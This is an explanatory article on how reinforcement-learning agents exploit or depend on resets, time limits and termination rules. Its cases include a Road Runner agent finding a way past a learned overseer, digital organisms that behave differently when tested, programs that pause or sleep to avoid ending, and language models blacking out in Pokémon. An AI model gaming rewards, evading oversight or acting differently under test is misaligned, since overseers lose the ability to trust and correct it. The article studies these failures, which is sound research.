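# How learning agents exploit, and come to depend on, episode resets, time limits and other training scaffolding

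## What episodes, resets and time limits are

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, receives a number (the reward) that scores what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers usually divide training into episodes, each a stretch of interaction from a starting state to an end. After each episode, they reset the environment, returning it to a starting state by means outside the agent's task.

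Resets, time limits and rules for stopping an episode are training scaffolding, which a designer adds around a task so that an agent can learn it. (The word has a separate meaning for agents built from language models, where it refers to the tools and prompts around the model.) Ideally, the trained agent's behaviour would not depend on the scaffolding, but some agents learn to exploit it for reward. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes an Atari agent that learned to die at a precise moment in Road Runner so that it could repeat part of the first level, where points come more easily. Other agents don't exploit the scaffolding but still learn poorly or behave badly once it is removed.

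### A robot learning to walk

Walker2D, a common test problem, has episodes, resets and a time limit. It simulates a two-legged robot in a two-dimensional world, with a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet joined by six motorised hinges. It comes with the open-source library of training environments that Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe in *Gymnasium* (2024). The Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, lists the test problem's settings on its *Walker2D* page.

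The state is the robot's situation, which the agent receives as 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the joints, and how fast everything is moving. An action is a set of six torques, one for each joint. Each action lasts 0.008 seconds of simulated time, and then the agent picks another. The reward for a step is 1 if the robot is still upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training consists of changing it.

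An agent that cared only about the next reward would lunge forward and fall on its face. What the agent maximises is therefore the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, in practice often close to 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward counts for about 37% as much if it arrives 100 steps later. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when there is no last step. If every step gives a reward of 1 and the walk goes on forever, the return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

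Each episode begins in a state drawn from the starting-state distribution, the set of possible starting states with their probabilities. In Walker2D, these states are nearly identical. The robot stands upright with its torso 1.25 metres up, and the simulator shifts each position and speed by a random amount of at most 0.005, so no episode ever begins with the robot lying on the floor.

### What the devices are for

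Resetting a simulator takes no effort because the software just writes new numbers into memory, but on a physical robot, somebody has to do the resetting. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that practises closing a door, which a person has to open again between attempts. They put the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, or a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. Resets also get the agent out of irreversible states, from which it cannot get back through its own actions, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object out of its reach.

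Time limits stop an agent from wasting its training. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* post mentions agents that would otherwise wander in circles forever, and adds that limits make experience more varied and easier to process in batches. Variety is probably the more important reason, because one long run can get stuck in a small part of the state space, whereas many short ones keep exposing the agent to new situations. Walker2D's limit is 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated walking.

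Early termination is a designer's rule that ends an episode when the agent enters a bad state, such as a fall. A Walker2D episode ends when the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees). The physics engine could keep simulating a fallen robot, and a user can switch the rule off. *Tutorial 5*, a practical guide to robot training, explains that without the rule the policy would keep learning from "messy failure motions". Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations* includes ready-made functions that end an episode for bad orientation, low height, joints past their limits or forbidden contact. Early termination also acts as an implicit penalty, because a robot that falls at step 50 loses the reward it would have earned afterwards.

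Many Atari games give the player several lives. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which made these games a standard test for learning agents, an episode ran until the game was over or five minutes of play had passed. This makes it hard for an agent to learn what losing a life means, because play resumes and little seems to have changed. The team behind DQN, a well-known Atari agent, therefore ended training episodes at every lost life, though they still scored the agent on whole games. In the experiments reported in *Dopamine* (2018), this helped in some of the simpler games, but earlier work had found that it hurts in others because the agent never sees the true consequences of a lost life. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) had already advised researchers to end episodes only at game over.

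Out-of-bounds rules end an episode when a robot leaves a permitted area. The boundary is often just the edge of the laboratory floor and has nothing to do with the task.

### What the end of an episode does to learning

Most current algorithms do not wait to see the whole return. They keep an estimate v(s) of the return to expect from each state s, and after every step they correct that estimate using the one for the state that came next, s′. This is bootstrapping. In the middle of an episode the algorithm moves v(s) towards an update target of

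r + γv(s′),

the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate of everything still to come. When the episode ends, the right target depends on why it ended.

A termination is an end that belongs to the task, after which no further reward is possible. The state that follows has a value of zero, so the target is just the reward r. Theorists represent this with an absorbing state, an imaginary state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward at every step. The formula for an endless return then covers finite episodes too. For example, three rewards of 1 followed by endless zeros add up to the same total as the three rewards alone.

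A truncation ends an episode from outside, usually through a time limit, when the episode could have continued. The agent could still have earned more reward, so the target stays at r + γv(s′). Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues set out this treatment in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and argued that many researchers were getting it wrong. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to this treatment as standard practice.

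Treating a time limit as a termination instead of a truncation makes a large difference to the value estimate. If a walking robot earns 1 per step and could walk forever, its state is worth 100 with γ = 0.99. When the time limit ends the episode at step 1,000, an algorithm that treats this as a truncation gives the last step a target of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, the same as for every earlier step. If the programmer has wrongly marked the step as terminal, its target is 1. The robot cannot see the clock, so if all walking states look alike to it, the algorithm has to fit a single estimate to these conflicting targets. With one step in a thousand marked terminal, the estimate settles where v = 1 + 0.99 × 0.999 × v, at about 91. With a limit of 100 steps, it settles at about 50.

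*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) handles the same bias differently, by running the simulation past the time limit until the missing rewards are too heavily discounted to matter. For the walker, 459 extra steps would bring the discounted sum of those rewards below 1.

Programmers also make the opposite mistake and bootstrap past a true termination. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the most common one-line error in computing returns. It credits the agent with rewards that can never arrive. If the algorithm happens to estimate the value of a fallen pose at 100, the step into the fall gets a target of 100 too, and falling looks as good as walking. Later experience doesn't correct the estimate, because no step ever starts from the fallen pose.

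Whether an ending is treated as a termination or a truncation can change the best policy. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race with a fixed number of laps. If crossing the line terminates the episode, the best policy may well be one that would crash just after the finish, since the episode ends before the crash can happen. If crossing the line is a truncation, the car should drive as though the race continued, which is slower and safer. When a time limit is part of the task, running out of time is a termination, and the agent's observations must include the time remaining, according to the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* page.

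The same page classes a robot's fall as a termination and its going out of bounds as a truncation. *Terminations*, part of the documentation for the robot-learning framework mjlab, also treats a fall as a termination, and it treats a time-out as a truncation. Treating a fall as terminal is a convention, since a fallen robot might get up again, and "no further reward is possible" holds only because the designer has decided so. *ReBound* (2026), on learning to drive, describes the consequence for collisions. Once a crash counts as terminal, the algorithm estimates the return up to the first crash and leaves out everything after it.

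Labelling an ending as a termination rather than a truncation can dominate what an agent learns. In an experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop a robot policy whenever it went wrong, and each stop counted as a termination. The additional reward used for fine-tuning was zero throughout, so the policy had no explicit reason to avoid being stopped. It still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate at the actual task collapsed. When an agent expects more reward, an early end acts as a penalty even if nobody meant it as one. The experimenters fixed the problem by treating each stop as a truncation.

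A task can also keep its resets without treating them as the end of an episode. In such a continuing task, all rewards count, including those that follow a reset. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, made continuing versions of several walking problems by removing the time limit, keeping the reset after a fall and adding a 10-point penalty for it. In the simplified example, if the starting pose is also worth 100, a step into a fall now gets a target of 1 − 10 + 0.99 × 100 = 90, compared with 1 in the episodic version. Lunging forward at full speed and taking the reset may therefore be sensible in the continuing version, although it is ruinous in the episodic one.

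### Exploits and dependence

A reset exploit is behaviour that earns reward by causing, avoiding or timing a reset or an episode's end, against the designer's intent. For example, a walker that falls often because speed earns more reward than balance is exploiting the reset if its designer wanted steady walking, but not if the designer chose a continuing task with a penalty for each fall, since it is then doing what the designer asked for.

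Reset dependence is learning or behaviour that works only while someone supplies resets, whether or not the agent seeks them. An agent trained in Walker2D can easily become dependent in this way, because the robot starts every episode on its feet and every fall ends the episode at once, so the agent gets no experience of lying on the ground. Without resets, it could fall once and never get up, even though it never did anything that looked like cheating. Learning can depend on resets too. Sharma and colleagues trained a standard algorithm with resets at intervals ranging from 1,000 to 200,000 steps, and the resulting policies got substantially worse as resets became rarer. In the extreme case, reset-free training, the agent learns in one long interaction with few or no resets, and an irreversible state can ruin the whole run. Wan and colleagues excluded Hopper, a one-legged robot similar to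 the walker, from their tests without resets because it cannot stand up again after a fall.

Exploits and dependence call for different repairs. A designer who closes the loophole in Road Runner has stopped an exploit, but the agent may be no better prepared for a world without resets. (Researchers also speak of "resetting" a neural network when they re-initialise its weights during training, which is a different thing.)

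There are four main views of where the fault lies. The first is that it lies in the written objective, because the agent maximised what the designer wrote down and that was not what the designer wanted. Pardo and colleagues blame the handling of time limits, and hold that much of the trouble goes away if the learning targets are correct or, where the limit is part of the task, if the agent can see how much time is left. Defenders of resets and early stops, who can cite the experiments of Wan and colleagues, answer that these make hard problems learnable and should stay. Sharma and colleagues want agents to train with few resets or none, because a robot working in a home will not have someone standing by to put everything back.

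## Recorded cases of agents exploiting deaths, resets and boundary rules

Much of the argument over where the fault lies is based on a few stories, mostly from games. Some involve evolution or search rather than reinforcement learning, but any method that keeps whatever scores best can end up using a reset in the same way. Some of the stories are much better documented than others.

### Deaths and lives

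In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. Dying at the right moment on level 1 benefits an agent because level 2 takes it a long time to master. *Trial without Error* calls this the Score Exploit and credits its discovery to a 2016 paper by Bellemare and colleagues, so the behaviour was known before the experiment began.

The experiment was an attempt to stop it. A researcher watched an agent play a slowed-down version of the game for 4.5 hours and blocked any action that would make it lose a life on level 1. Each time, the agent had to take a safe action instead and received a penalty. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and used it to oversee the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

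Deaths were rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no overseer. Videos showed that the agent had found another way to die, by moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. These images were unlike most of the Blocker's training data, which is presumably why it did not block the agent. The agent was also penalised only when it was blocked, so a death that the Blocker missed brought no extra penalty and the same reward as before.

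The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. The agent had died about once every 200 frames without oversight, and on average once every 500 with the failed Blocker and once every 10,000 with the corrected one. These rates count every death on level 1, including those from clumsy play, so they don't show how often the agent used the exploit. The deaths never stopped entirely, and a longer run might have revealed a third way past the Blocker.

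The researchers also tried a heavy penalty with no blocking. They set it well above the best total the agent could earn in an episode, so dying could never be worthwhile. The agent still died from time to time, but those deaths can't have been exploits. When the researchers looked into the same problem in Pong, they found that the agent kept forgetting what it had learned about the penalised action, and that it made far fewer mistakes once they switched learning off. Deaths that persist despite a heavy penalty may therefore come from forgetting rather than from a loophole.

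The second well-documented case comes from Q\*bert, a game of hopping between platforms. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents with an evolution strategy, which makes hundreds of randomly altered copies of a neural network, plays one episode with each, and averages the best of them into the next network. One agent gathered some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it let an enemy come close and jumped off the platform, and the enemy jumped after it and died too. The agent lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn an extra one, so it could keep repeating the process.

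The team let episodes run across several lives so that agents could learn strategies that span more than one. If they had ended each training episode at the first lost life, as the DQN team did, the agent would have gained nothing from the extra life. The usual advice to end episodes only at game over therefore does not prevent this exploit. Mislabelled episode endings cannot have caused it, because an evolution strategy scores whole episodes and does not use the bootstrapped targets that such errors would corrupt.

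There are two versions of what happened. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, and in their version the game, for some unknown reason, does not count the jump as a lost life. That would make the exploit a bug, whereas in the original account it is a trade that the game's scoring allows. Chrabaszcz and Hutter put their names to both papers. The original is more specific, and the caption to its screenshots also mentions the points for another life, so it is probably the one to trust. It comes with a video but no count of how many training runs found the trick. (The same paper reports a separate bug in which the platforms blink and the score climbs to nearly a million. That one has nothing to do with dying.)

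An older case involves playfun, a program that plays Nintendo games but does not learn by trial and error. The paper on it appeared in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2013*, the proceedings of a joke conference held on 1 April, but the program is real and its programmer released videos of it playing. A companion program analyses a short recording of a person playing and picks out numbers in the console's memory that tend to go up. Playfun then tries button presses in an emulator, looking up to 800 frames ahead, and commits to those that raise these numbers, ten frames at a time.

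In Bubble Bobble, playfun began by wasting its lives. The player's character, a small dinosaur, reappears in a corner soon after it dies, and the programmer explained that dying "just looks like a fast way of warping to the corner". In many games, little changes in memory between a death and the player's reappearance, so a program that doesn't look ahead beyond that interval cannot detect that it has died. The programmer listed this as a weakness of the design, because choosing how far to look ahead requires knowing how long each game takes to bring a player back.

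### Avoiding the end

On its last life in Bubble Bobble, playfun played far more carefully. When every sequence it could find ended badly, it paused the game for about a thousand frames, kept generating new sequences until a good one turned up, then unpaused and killed three monsters.

Tetris gives a few points for each piece placed, so playfun dropped pieces as fast as it could, stacked them worse than chance and completed no lines. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed, which kept it from losing. The programmer also suspected, from the pauses in Bubble Bobble, that a paused game counted as slight progress, since numbers such as the current position in the music keep rising. Playfun could pause only because the person in the recording had pressed Start to get through the menus.

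The results for both games come from a single run of the program, and the explanations are the programmer's guesses. Because playfun could look ahead to the end of the game, the case is also little evidence about agents that have to learn from games they have already lost.

Evolved programs got around a limit on processor time in a similar way. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving patches and keeping those that pass the most tests. In one project that Lehman and colleagues describe, the researchers capped each candidate's processor time to avoid runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which computed nothing and so never reached the cap.

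Other systems have benefited from ending a game. In 1997 a class at the University of Texas held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, and one student entered an evolved neural network. It won many games by making an opening move very far from the centre. The opposing programs expanded their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit under a rule meant to deal with broken programs.

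### Out-of-bounds rules and stoppages

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. An episode lasted 240 steps. The first 96, when the hiders could prepare while the seekers stood still, carried no reward, so the hiders could earn at most 144 points. An agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square lost 10 points.

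Packt Hub, a technology news site that summarised the researchers' list of surprising behaviours, reports that without the penalty hiders would "in rare cases" take a box and run endlessly. The box blocked the seekers' view, and nothing on the open ground cornered the hider. Baker and colleagues' own short list of exploits includes hiders that ran away from the environment behind boxes and seekers that rode on boxes without touching the ground.

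The running happened where no rule applied, and adding one fixed the problem, so this wasn't an exploit of a boundary rule. But in the football and tic-tac-toe cases, the advantage came from the rule.

Hiders seem to have learned to run when they had little to build with. Baker and colleagues trained agents in seven settings that differed in how much the environment varied between episodes. In the three settings with randomly placed walls, the agents went through all six stages of strategy that the paper describes, including building forts and locking ramps away. In two of the four settings without walls, both with one-agent teams, hiders learned to run away with boxes as movable shields, and the agents did not progress past the second stage. It is unclear whether these hiders also left the play area. Richer surroundings seem to have made running less attractive without the need for a rule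 against it.

The football story is much less solid. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a football simulator for training agents. According to an anecdote that goes back to a conference talk, one agent learned to kick the ball out of play instead of shooting. The goalkeeper had to leave the goal to take the throw-in, which left the goal open. This could well have happened, because a stoppage that moves the goalkeeper helps an attacker a lot. But the anecdote includes neither a description of the reward nor the number of training runs, so it is weak evidence.

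Another group reports on its project page, *multiagent team*, that agents came to rely completely on offsides in some of its training scenarios in the same simulator. An offside stops play and gives the ball to the defending side. Human defenders set offside traps on purpose, so the agents may simply have discovered a legitimate football tactic. In that case, it would be hard to call the behaviour an exploit, even if the designers disliked it.

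### Starting positions and test conditions

A reset also gives the agent a starting position, which may itself be an advantage. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from blocks and scored them on their average speed along the ground over a ten-second simulated lifetime. Sims hoped they would evolve limbs or a snake-like crawl. According to Lehman and colleagues, the first creatures to do well were tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

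Every trial began with the creature already standing, so it did no work to gain its height. It could fall only once per trial, but one fall was enough to score well in ten seconds. Over ten minutes, the same fall would have added almost nothing to its average speed. Sims solved the problem without lengthening the trials by letting each body settle before scoring began, so that it could no longer gain energy from its starting height.

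Charles Ofria studied digital organisms that exploited a test. These organisms are small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space in a computer. Performing certain tasks let an organism run its code faster and so copy itself faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, which required keeping their copying speed from improving. He therefore had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

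Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They therefore passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment.

Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the real ones. This helped, but speeds still rose because some organisms now performed the speed-raising tasks only part of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it gained from the tasks afterwards. Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking copying speeds down each line of descent, rather than relying on a one-off test, and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

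Ofria co-wrote the collection, so the account is first-hand, though it gives no figures. The sequence of repairs is more informative than the fact that organisms played dead. Making the test look exactly like the real environment removed the cue that organisms had used to recognize it, but an organism still needed to pass only once, and random behavior was enough for that.

### Language models that faint on purpose

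In 2025 two language models playing Pokémon did something similar to playfun's trips to the corner. When every Pokémon in the player's party has fainted, the player blacks out, loses half their money and reappears at a Pokémon Center. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model family, describes a "black-out" strategy in which the model made its own party faint to trigger this. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a commentary on the report, quotes the full passage, which says the model did this instead of trying to find its way out.

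The runs came from a hobby project by a software engineer with no connection to Google. The developer's *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) explains that the system plays Pokémon Blue on its own. The model works from a text record that includes its goals and a summary of earlier events. If a false statement gets into that record, the model may treat it as true for a long time. Google's report calls this context poisoning and attributes the black-outs to it. In another of the report's examples, the model goes in and out of a house to try to get a guard elsewhere to move.

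The essay *on getting unstuck* describes Claude, Anthropic's model, repeatedly knocking out its own Pokémon because it thought a blackout might take it somewhere other than a Pokémon Center. Claude was wrong about this, so blacking out could not take it where it wanted to go.

The Gemini and Claude cases resemble Bubble Bobble but have a different cause. The Road Runner agent died on purpose because dying had repeatedly earned it points. The accounts of Gemini and Claude contain no sign that either model had learned to black out from reward in the game, where a blackout costs money. Both models blacked out because they had written a plan to do so, though Claude's plan was a bad one. A person lost in a cave might sensibly do the same. The cases are therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning teaches language models to seek resets, but better evidence that a model that knows about a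 reset will consider using it when stuck.

It is also unclear whether newer models still do this. A 2026 blog post, *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Fable 5 had completed the game from screenshots alone, whereas earlier Claude models needed elaborate helper software. The blogger complains that Anthropic published neither the number of steps nor the number of attempts. A model that can finish the game has less need to black out as a last resort, but the announcement doesn't show how often Fable 5 did so.

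### What the cases share

Most of the exploits that use a death or a restart come down to one comparison. Suppose an agent in state s can trigger a reset that earns it a reward r at once and, k steps later, puts it in state s₀. Write c for the return it can expect if it carries on without the reset. Triggering the reset pays when

r + γᵏv(s₀) > c.

In Road Runner, r is about zero, but the earlier part of level 1 is worth more to the agent than level 2. In Q\*bert, the agent ends up with the same number of lives and also gains the points for the enemy. In Bubble Bobble, k is small enough that the benefit of the new position falls within the program's limited lookahead.

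No single rule for ending episodes is safe with every reward. If every death is terminal, the value of what follows drops to zero, and the Road Runner and Q\*bert tricks no longer benefit the agent. But when continuing is worth less than zero, the agent does better by ending the episode. If leaving the play area had ended the episode in hide-and-seek, a seeker losing a point at every step would have done well to run straight for the edge. A simulated wolf similarly learned to run into a rock to avoid the penalty for each second of a hunt. Terminal endings also encourage recklessness just before them, as with the racing car that crashes past the finish line, and a one-legged hopper may dive forward as its time limit approaches.

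The cases differ in whether the game or the researchers set the rule, which affects whether the exploit still works after training. Extra lives in Q\*bert and blackouts in Pokémon are part of the games, so an agent can keep exploiting them for as long as it plays. The upright start in Sims's trials and Ofria's separate test were both part of the researchers' setup. A tower that scores well by falling over is useless once nobody stands it up again. Only this second, smaller group shows agents exploiting training scaffolding in the strict sense.

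### How common such exploits are

These cases don't show how often agents behave this way. Lehman and colleagues gathered their stories by writing to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, and published 32 of the 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. They take the variety of the stories as a sign that such surprises are common. The variety does show that many different set-ups can produce surprises, but people sent in stories because they were surprising, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened.

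Published cases can also understate how common exploits are. According to the same paper, researchers tend to treat an exploit as an obstacle, fix it and carry on, so most exploits are never published. *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's post on its hide-and-seek work, says that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics. That remark covers exploits of every kind, and endless running was one of the rare ones.

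A few of the sources provide a partial basis for estimating how often agents exploit these features. The paper on playfun covers all seven games its programmer tried, and the program exploited a death or the pause button in two of them. That is too small a sample to generalise from, and the program was unusual. The hide-and-seek comparison is better because it varied the conditions, but it has only seven settings and concerns running away more than boundaries. *Trial without Error* measured death rates under three kinds of oversight, but in a game that the researchers already knew had a loophole.

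An agent that has learned an exploit may not show it every time. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the network that had found the blinking platforms in Q\*bert, it failed to trigger the bug in 22 of 30 games, although the games differed only in their opening moments. Someone watching just three or four of those games could easily have missed the bug.

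## The view that the written objective is at fault

On this view, if dying early or standing still earns the highest return under the designer's reward and ending rules, then an agent that learns to do so has been trained successfully. The mistake is in the reward or the ending rules, and the designer should correct them.

Stated so broadly, the view can explain any behaviour, because every behaviour is optimal under some objective. It can be tested in a particular case by checking whether the odd behaviour earns more than the intended one under the reward as written, and whether changing the reward gets rid of it.

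### When every step costs

Because no reward follows a termination, ending an episode pays whenever the rest of it would bring less than zero. A designer can create that situation by accident, just by adding a constant c to every reward. In a task that never ends, this raises the return of every policy by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the best. In an episode that ends after T steps, the return changes by

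c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

which depends on T. With γ = 0.99 and c = −1, an episode of 10 steps loses 9.6 points and an endless one loses 100. An agent that can end the episode early now has a good reason to do so, although the designer may have thought of the change as harmless.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved an extreme version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always takes the action with the highest value. In their model, the environment answers each action with an observation and a reward, and the agent dies if no answer comes. The probabilities of the possible answers can therefore add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance of death. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the value of an action a is a sum over the possible answers e:

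value(a) = Σ P(e | a) × (reward in e + discounted value of what follows).

If action a means certain death, every P(e | a) is zero, and so is the sum. If all rewards are negative, any action that might let the agent survive has a value below zero. Zero is then the best possible value, so the agent takes a fatal action as soon as it can. If rewards are never negative, zero is the worst possible value, and the agent avoids certain death as long as some other action has a value above zero. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is enough to turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one.

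The proof assumes that death is certain, immediate and final, and that every reward is negative. When rewards are mixed, the agent's best choice depends on the expected total, so an agent that takes small penalties on the way to a large reward has no reason to quit. Death must be final because a reset in a continuing task leads to more steps, which also bring negative rewards. A reset then helps the agent only if it leads to a better position.

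For the incentive to work, the agent must also know that it can die. Martin and colleagues showed that a similar agent that must learn about its environment grows more and more confident that it will survive, however dangerous its surroundings are, because it observes only the moments it lives through. An agent that trains in episodes, by contrast, can die thousands of times and learn from each death, so episodic training provides this knowledge.

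(The same authors suggest a use for their result. An agent with negative rewards might destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, which would act as a tripwire against runaway self-improvement. They concede that a suicidal agent would be a danger in itself.)

Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, found the same trap in a problem small enough to plot. Their controller balances a pendulum by applying a torque of θ times its angle from upright. It incurs a cost at every step for leaning and for effort. The best θ is about −0.1, which pushes the pendulum gently back. When the researchers ended each episode as soon as the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians, a second low-cost setting appeared at θ = 0.5, which pushes the pendulum over and so ends the episode before more cost builds up.

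A penalty for ending the episode, or a bonus for each step before the end, can fix this. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest converting costs into rewards between 0 and 1 by default, which avoids having to tune the penalty or bonus. In some of their tests, however, the conversion slowed learning. They also thought earlier researchers had not stressed the danger enough.

### The wolf and the sheep

In 2021, a story about a simulated wolf spread widely on the Chinese internet. The wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock, and lost 0.1 for every second it took. After 20,000 training iterations, it had learned to run into the rock. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes how young people saw their own burnout in the wolf.

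Suppose a chase lasts 20 seconds and succeeds with probability p. The chase is worth 10p − 2 on average, and an immediate crash is worth −1. Chasing is better only if

10p − 2 > −1, or p > 0.1.

If a chase takes 20 seconds, a wolf that catches a sheep in fewer than one chase in ten does better to hit the rock. For a chase of T seconds, the threshold is (0.1T − 1)/10. At 10 seconds it is zero, so the wolf should always try. At 60 seconds it is 50%, and beyond 110 seconds the wolf does better to hit the rock even if it is certain to catch the sheep.

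This calculation assumes that the wolf can crash at once, that a chase takes the full 20 seconds whether or not it succeeds, that the game then ends, and that later rewards count in full. The 20-second figure is also an assumption, because the published account doesn't give the length of a hunt. If the rock were five seconds away, crashing would lose the wolf 1.5 points and the threshold would drop to 5%. The chance to catch a second sheep would lower it further.

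Crashing may therefore have been the best choice for a clumsy wolf, but a skilled wolf would earn more under the same reward by hunting. One of the game's designers said that the main problem was too little training, and with more iterations the wolf did learn to catch sheep. As ChinAI reports it, the designer mentioned no change to the reward. If the reward did stay the same, the intended behavior was already the best policy under the written objective, and the wolf had got stuck before learning it.

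This is a problem for the simple form of the view, though its defenders can reply that a reward has to suit a beginner as well as an expert. Here, a 3-point penalty for hitting the rock would easily have done that, because a 20-second chase would then score better than a crash even if the wolf had no chance of a catch. The account is second-hand and includes no catch rates, so we can't tell from it whether longer training alone fixed the behavior. But the same arithmetic applies to any agent that is penalized for each step and can choose when to stop, perhaps including a language model that declares a task done too soon.

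### Paying an agent to stay alive

Designers often counter the temptation to end an episode with an alive bonus, such as the 1 point that Walker2D gives for each step the robot stays upright. Too large a bonus causes the opposite problem. Suppose a robot can stand still forever and earn a bonus b at every step. If it walks, it also earns v per step for its speed, but it falls with probability q at each step, which terminates the episode. Standing is worth b/(1 − γ), and walking is worth (b + v)/(1 − γ(1 − q)). Walking is better only when

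q < (v/b) × (1 − γ)/γ.

With γ = 0.99 and b = v = 1, the robot should walk only if it falls less than about once in 99 steps. Raising the bonus to 5 lowers that threshold to once in 495 steps. Early in training, the robot falls much more often than that, so it may learn to stand still and then have little reason to try anything else. With no bonus, standing earns nothing and any forward movement is better, including a lunge that ends in a fall.

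An experiment in *Learning to Locomote* (2020) fits this view well. The researchers trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, and the bonus of 1 gave clearly the best results. They associate bonuses that are too small with falling forward and ones that are too large with standing still. The experiment used one robot and one learning algorithm, so the right bonus may well differ elsewhere.

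Large survival bonuses are still in use. For a humanoid robot with extra limbs, *A Hierarchical Framework for Humanoid Locomotion with Supernumerary Limbs* (2025) gives survival a weight of 5.0 per step, while the weights for imitating a recorded human walk add up to 0.22. This imbalance, under the motto "Survive First, Imitate Later", is meant to let the robot depart from the recording whenever it is about to fall.

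A bonus that works for one robot can also become a penalty for another. *PhySA* (2026) reused a reward designed for a standard simulated humanoid, which gets an alive bonus as long as its height is at least 1.1 metres. The new robot, the Unitree G1, is only 0.793 metres tall by the same measure, so it could never earn the bonus and lost 10 points at every step, however well it walked. If a fall ends the episode, the best policy under such a reward is to fall immediately.

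The team lowered the threshold to 0.610 metres to match the robot's body, and the bonus went from never firing to firing 94.1% of the time. Training became normal again, but the smoother walking the team had hoped to reproduce still didn't appear, so the backwards reward was not the only problem.

### Rewards that an algorithm learns

The same errors occur when nobody writes the reward by hand. In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. One popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a classifier called a discriminator to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. The discriminator outputs D, the estimated probability that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward increases with D.

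Two formulas for that reward are common: −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. Both give more reward for better imitation, but *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that the first also rewards the agent for every extra step, while the second penalizes it.

Their example has three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. Another agent returns from the middle to the start once before going on to the goal. With the positive formula, a well-trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for the step from start to middle, 0.48 for the step to the goal, and almost nothing for the step back, which the expert never took. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77 and the detour earns 1.06, so the agent does better by repeating the first step than by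 copying the expert exactly.

Kostrikov and colleagues then replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, it still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Staying upright is a large part of what Hopper requires, so a survival bonus alone could look like successful imitation. On a robot-arm task that rewards finishing quickly, the positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

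In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned the three-state example into a test for this fault. The agent can move back and forth between two states until a ten-step limit, or move to the third and end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version of the test and −1 in the other. The researchers ran three public implementations of GAIL 15 times each. Two of them matched the expert in the +1 version and did worse than random actions in the −1 version, and the third had the opposite pattern. Although all three implemented the same algorithm, the version each could solve depended on the sign of the reward it used.

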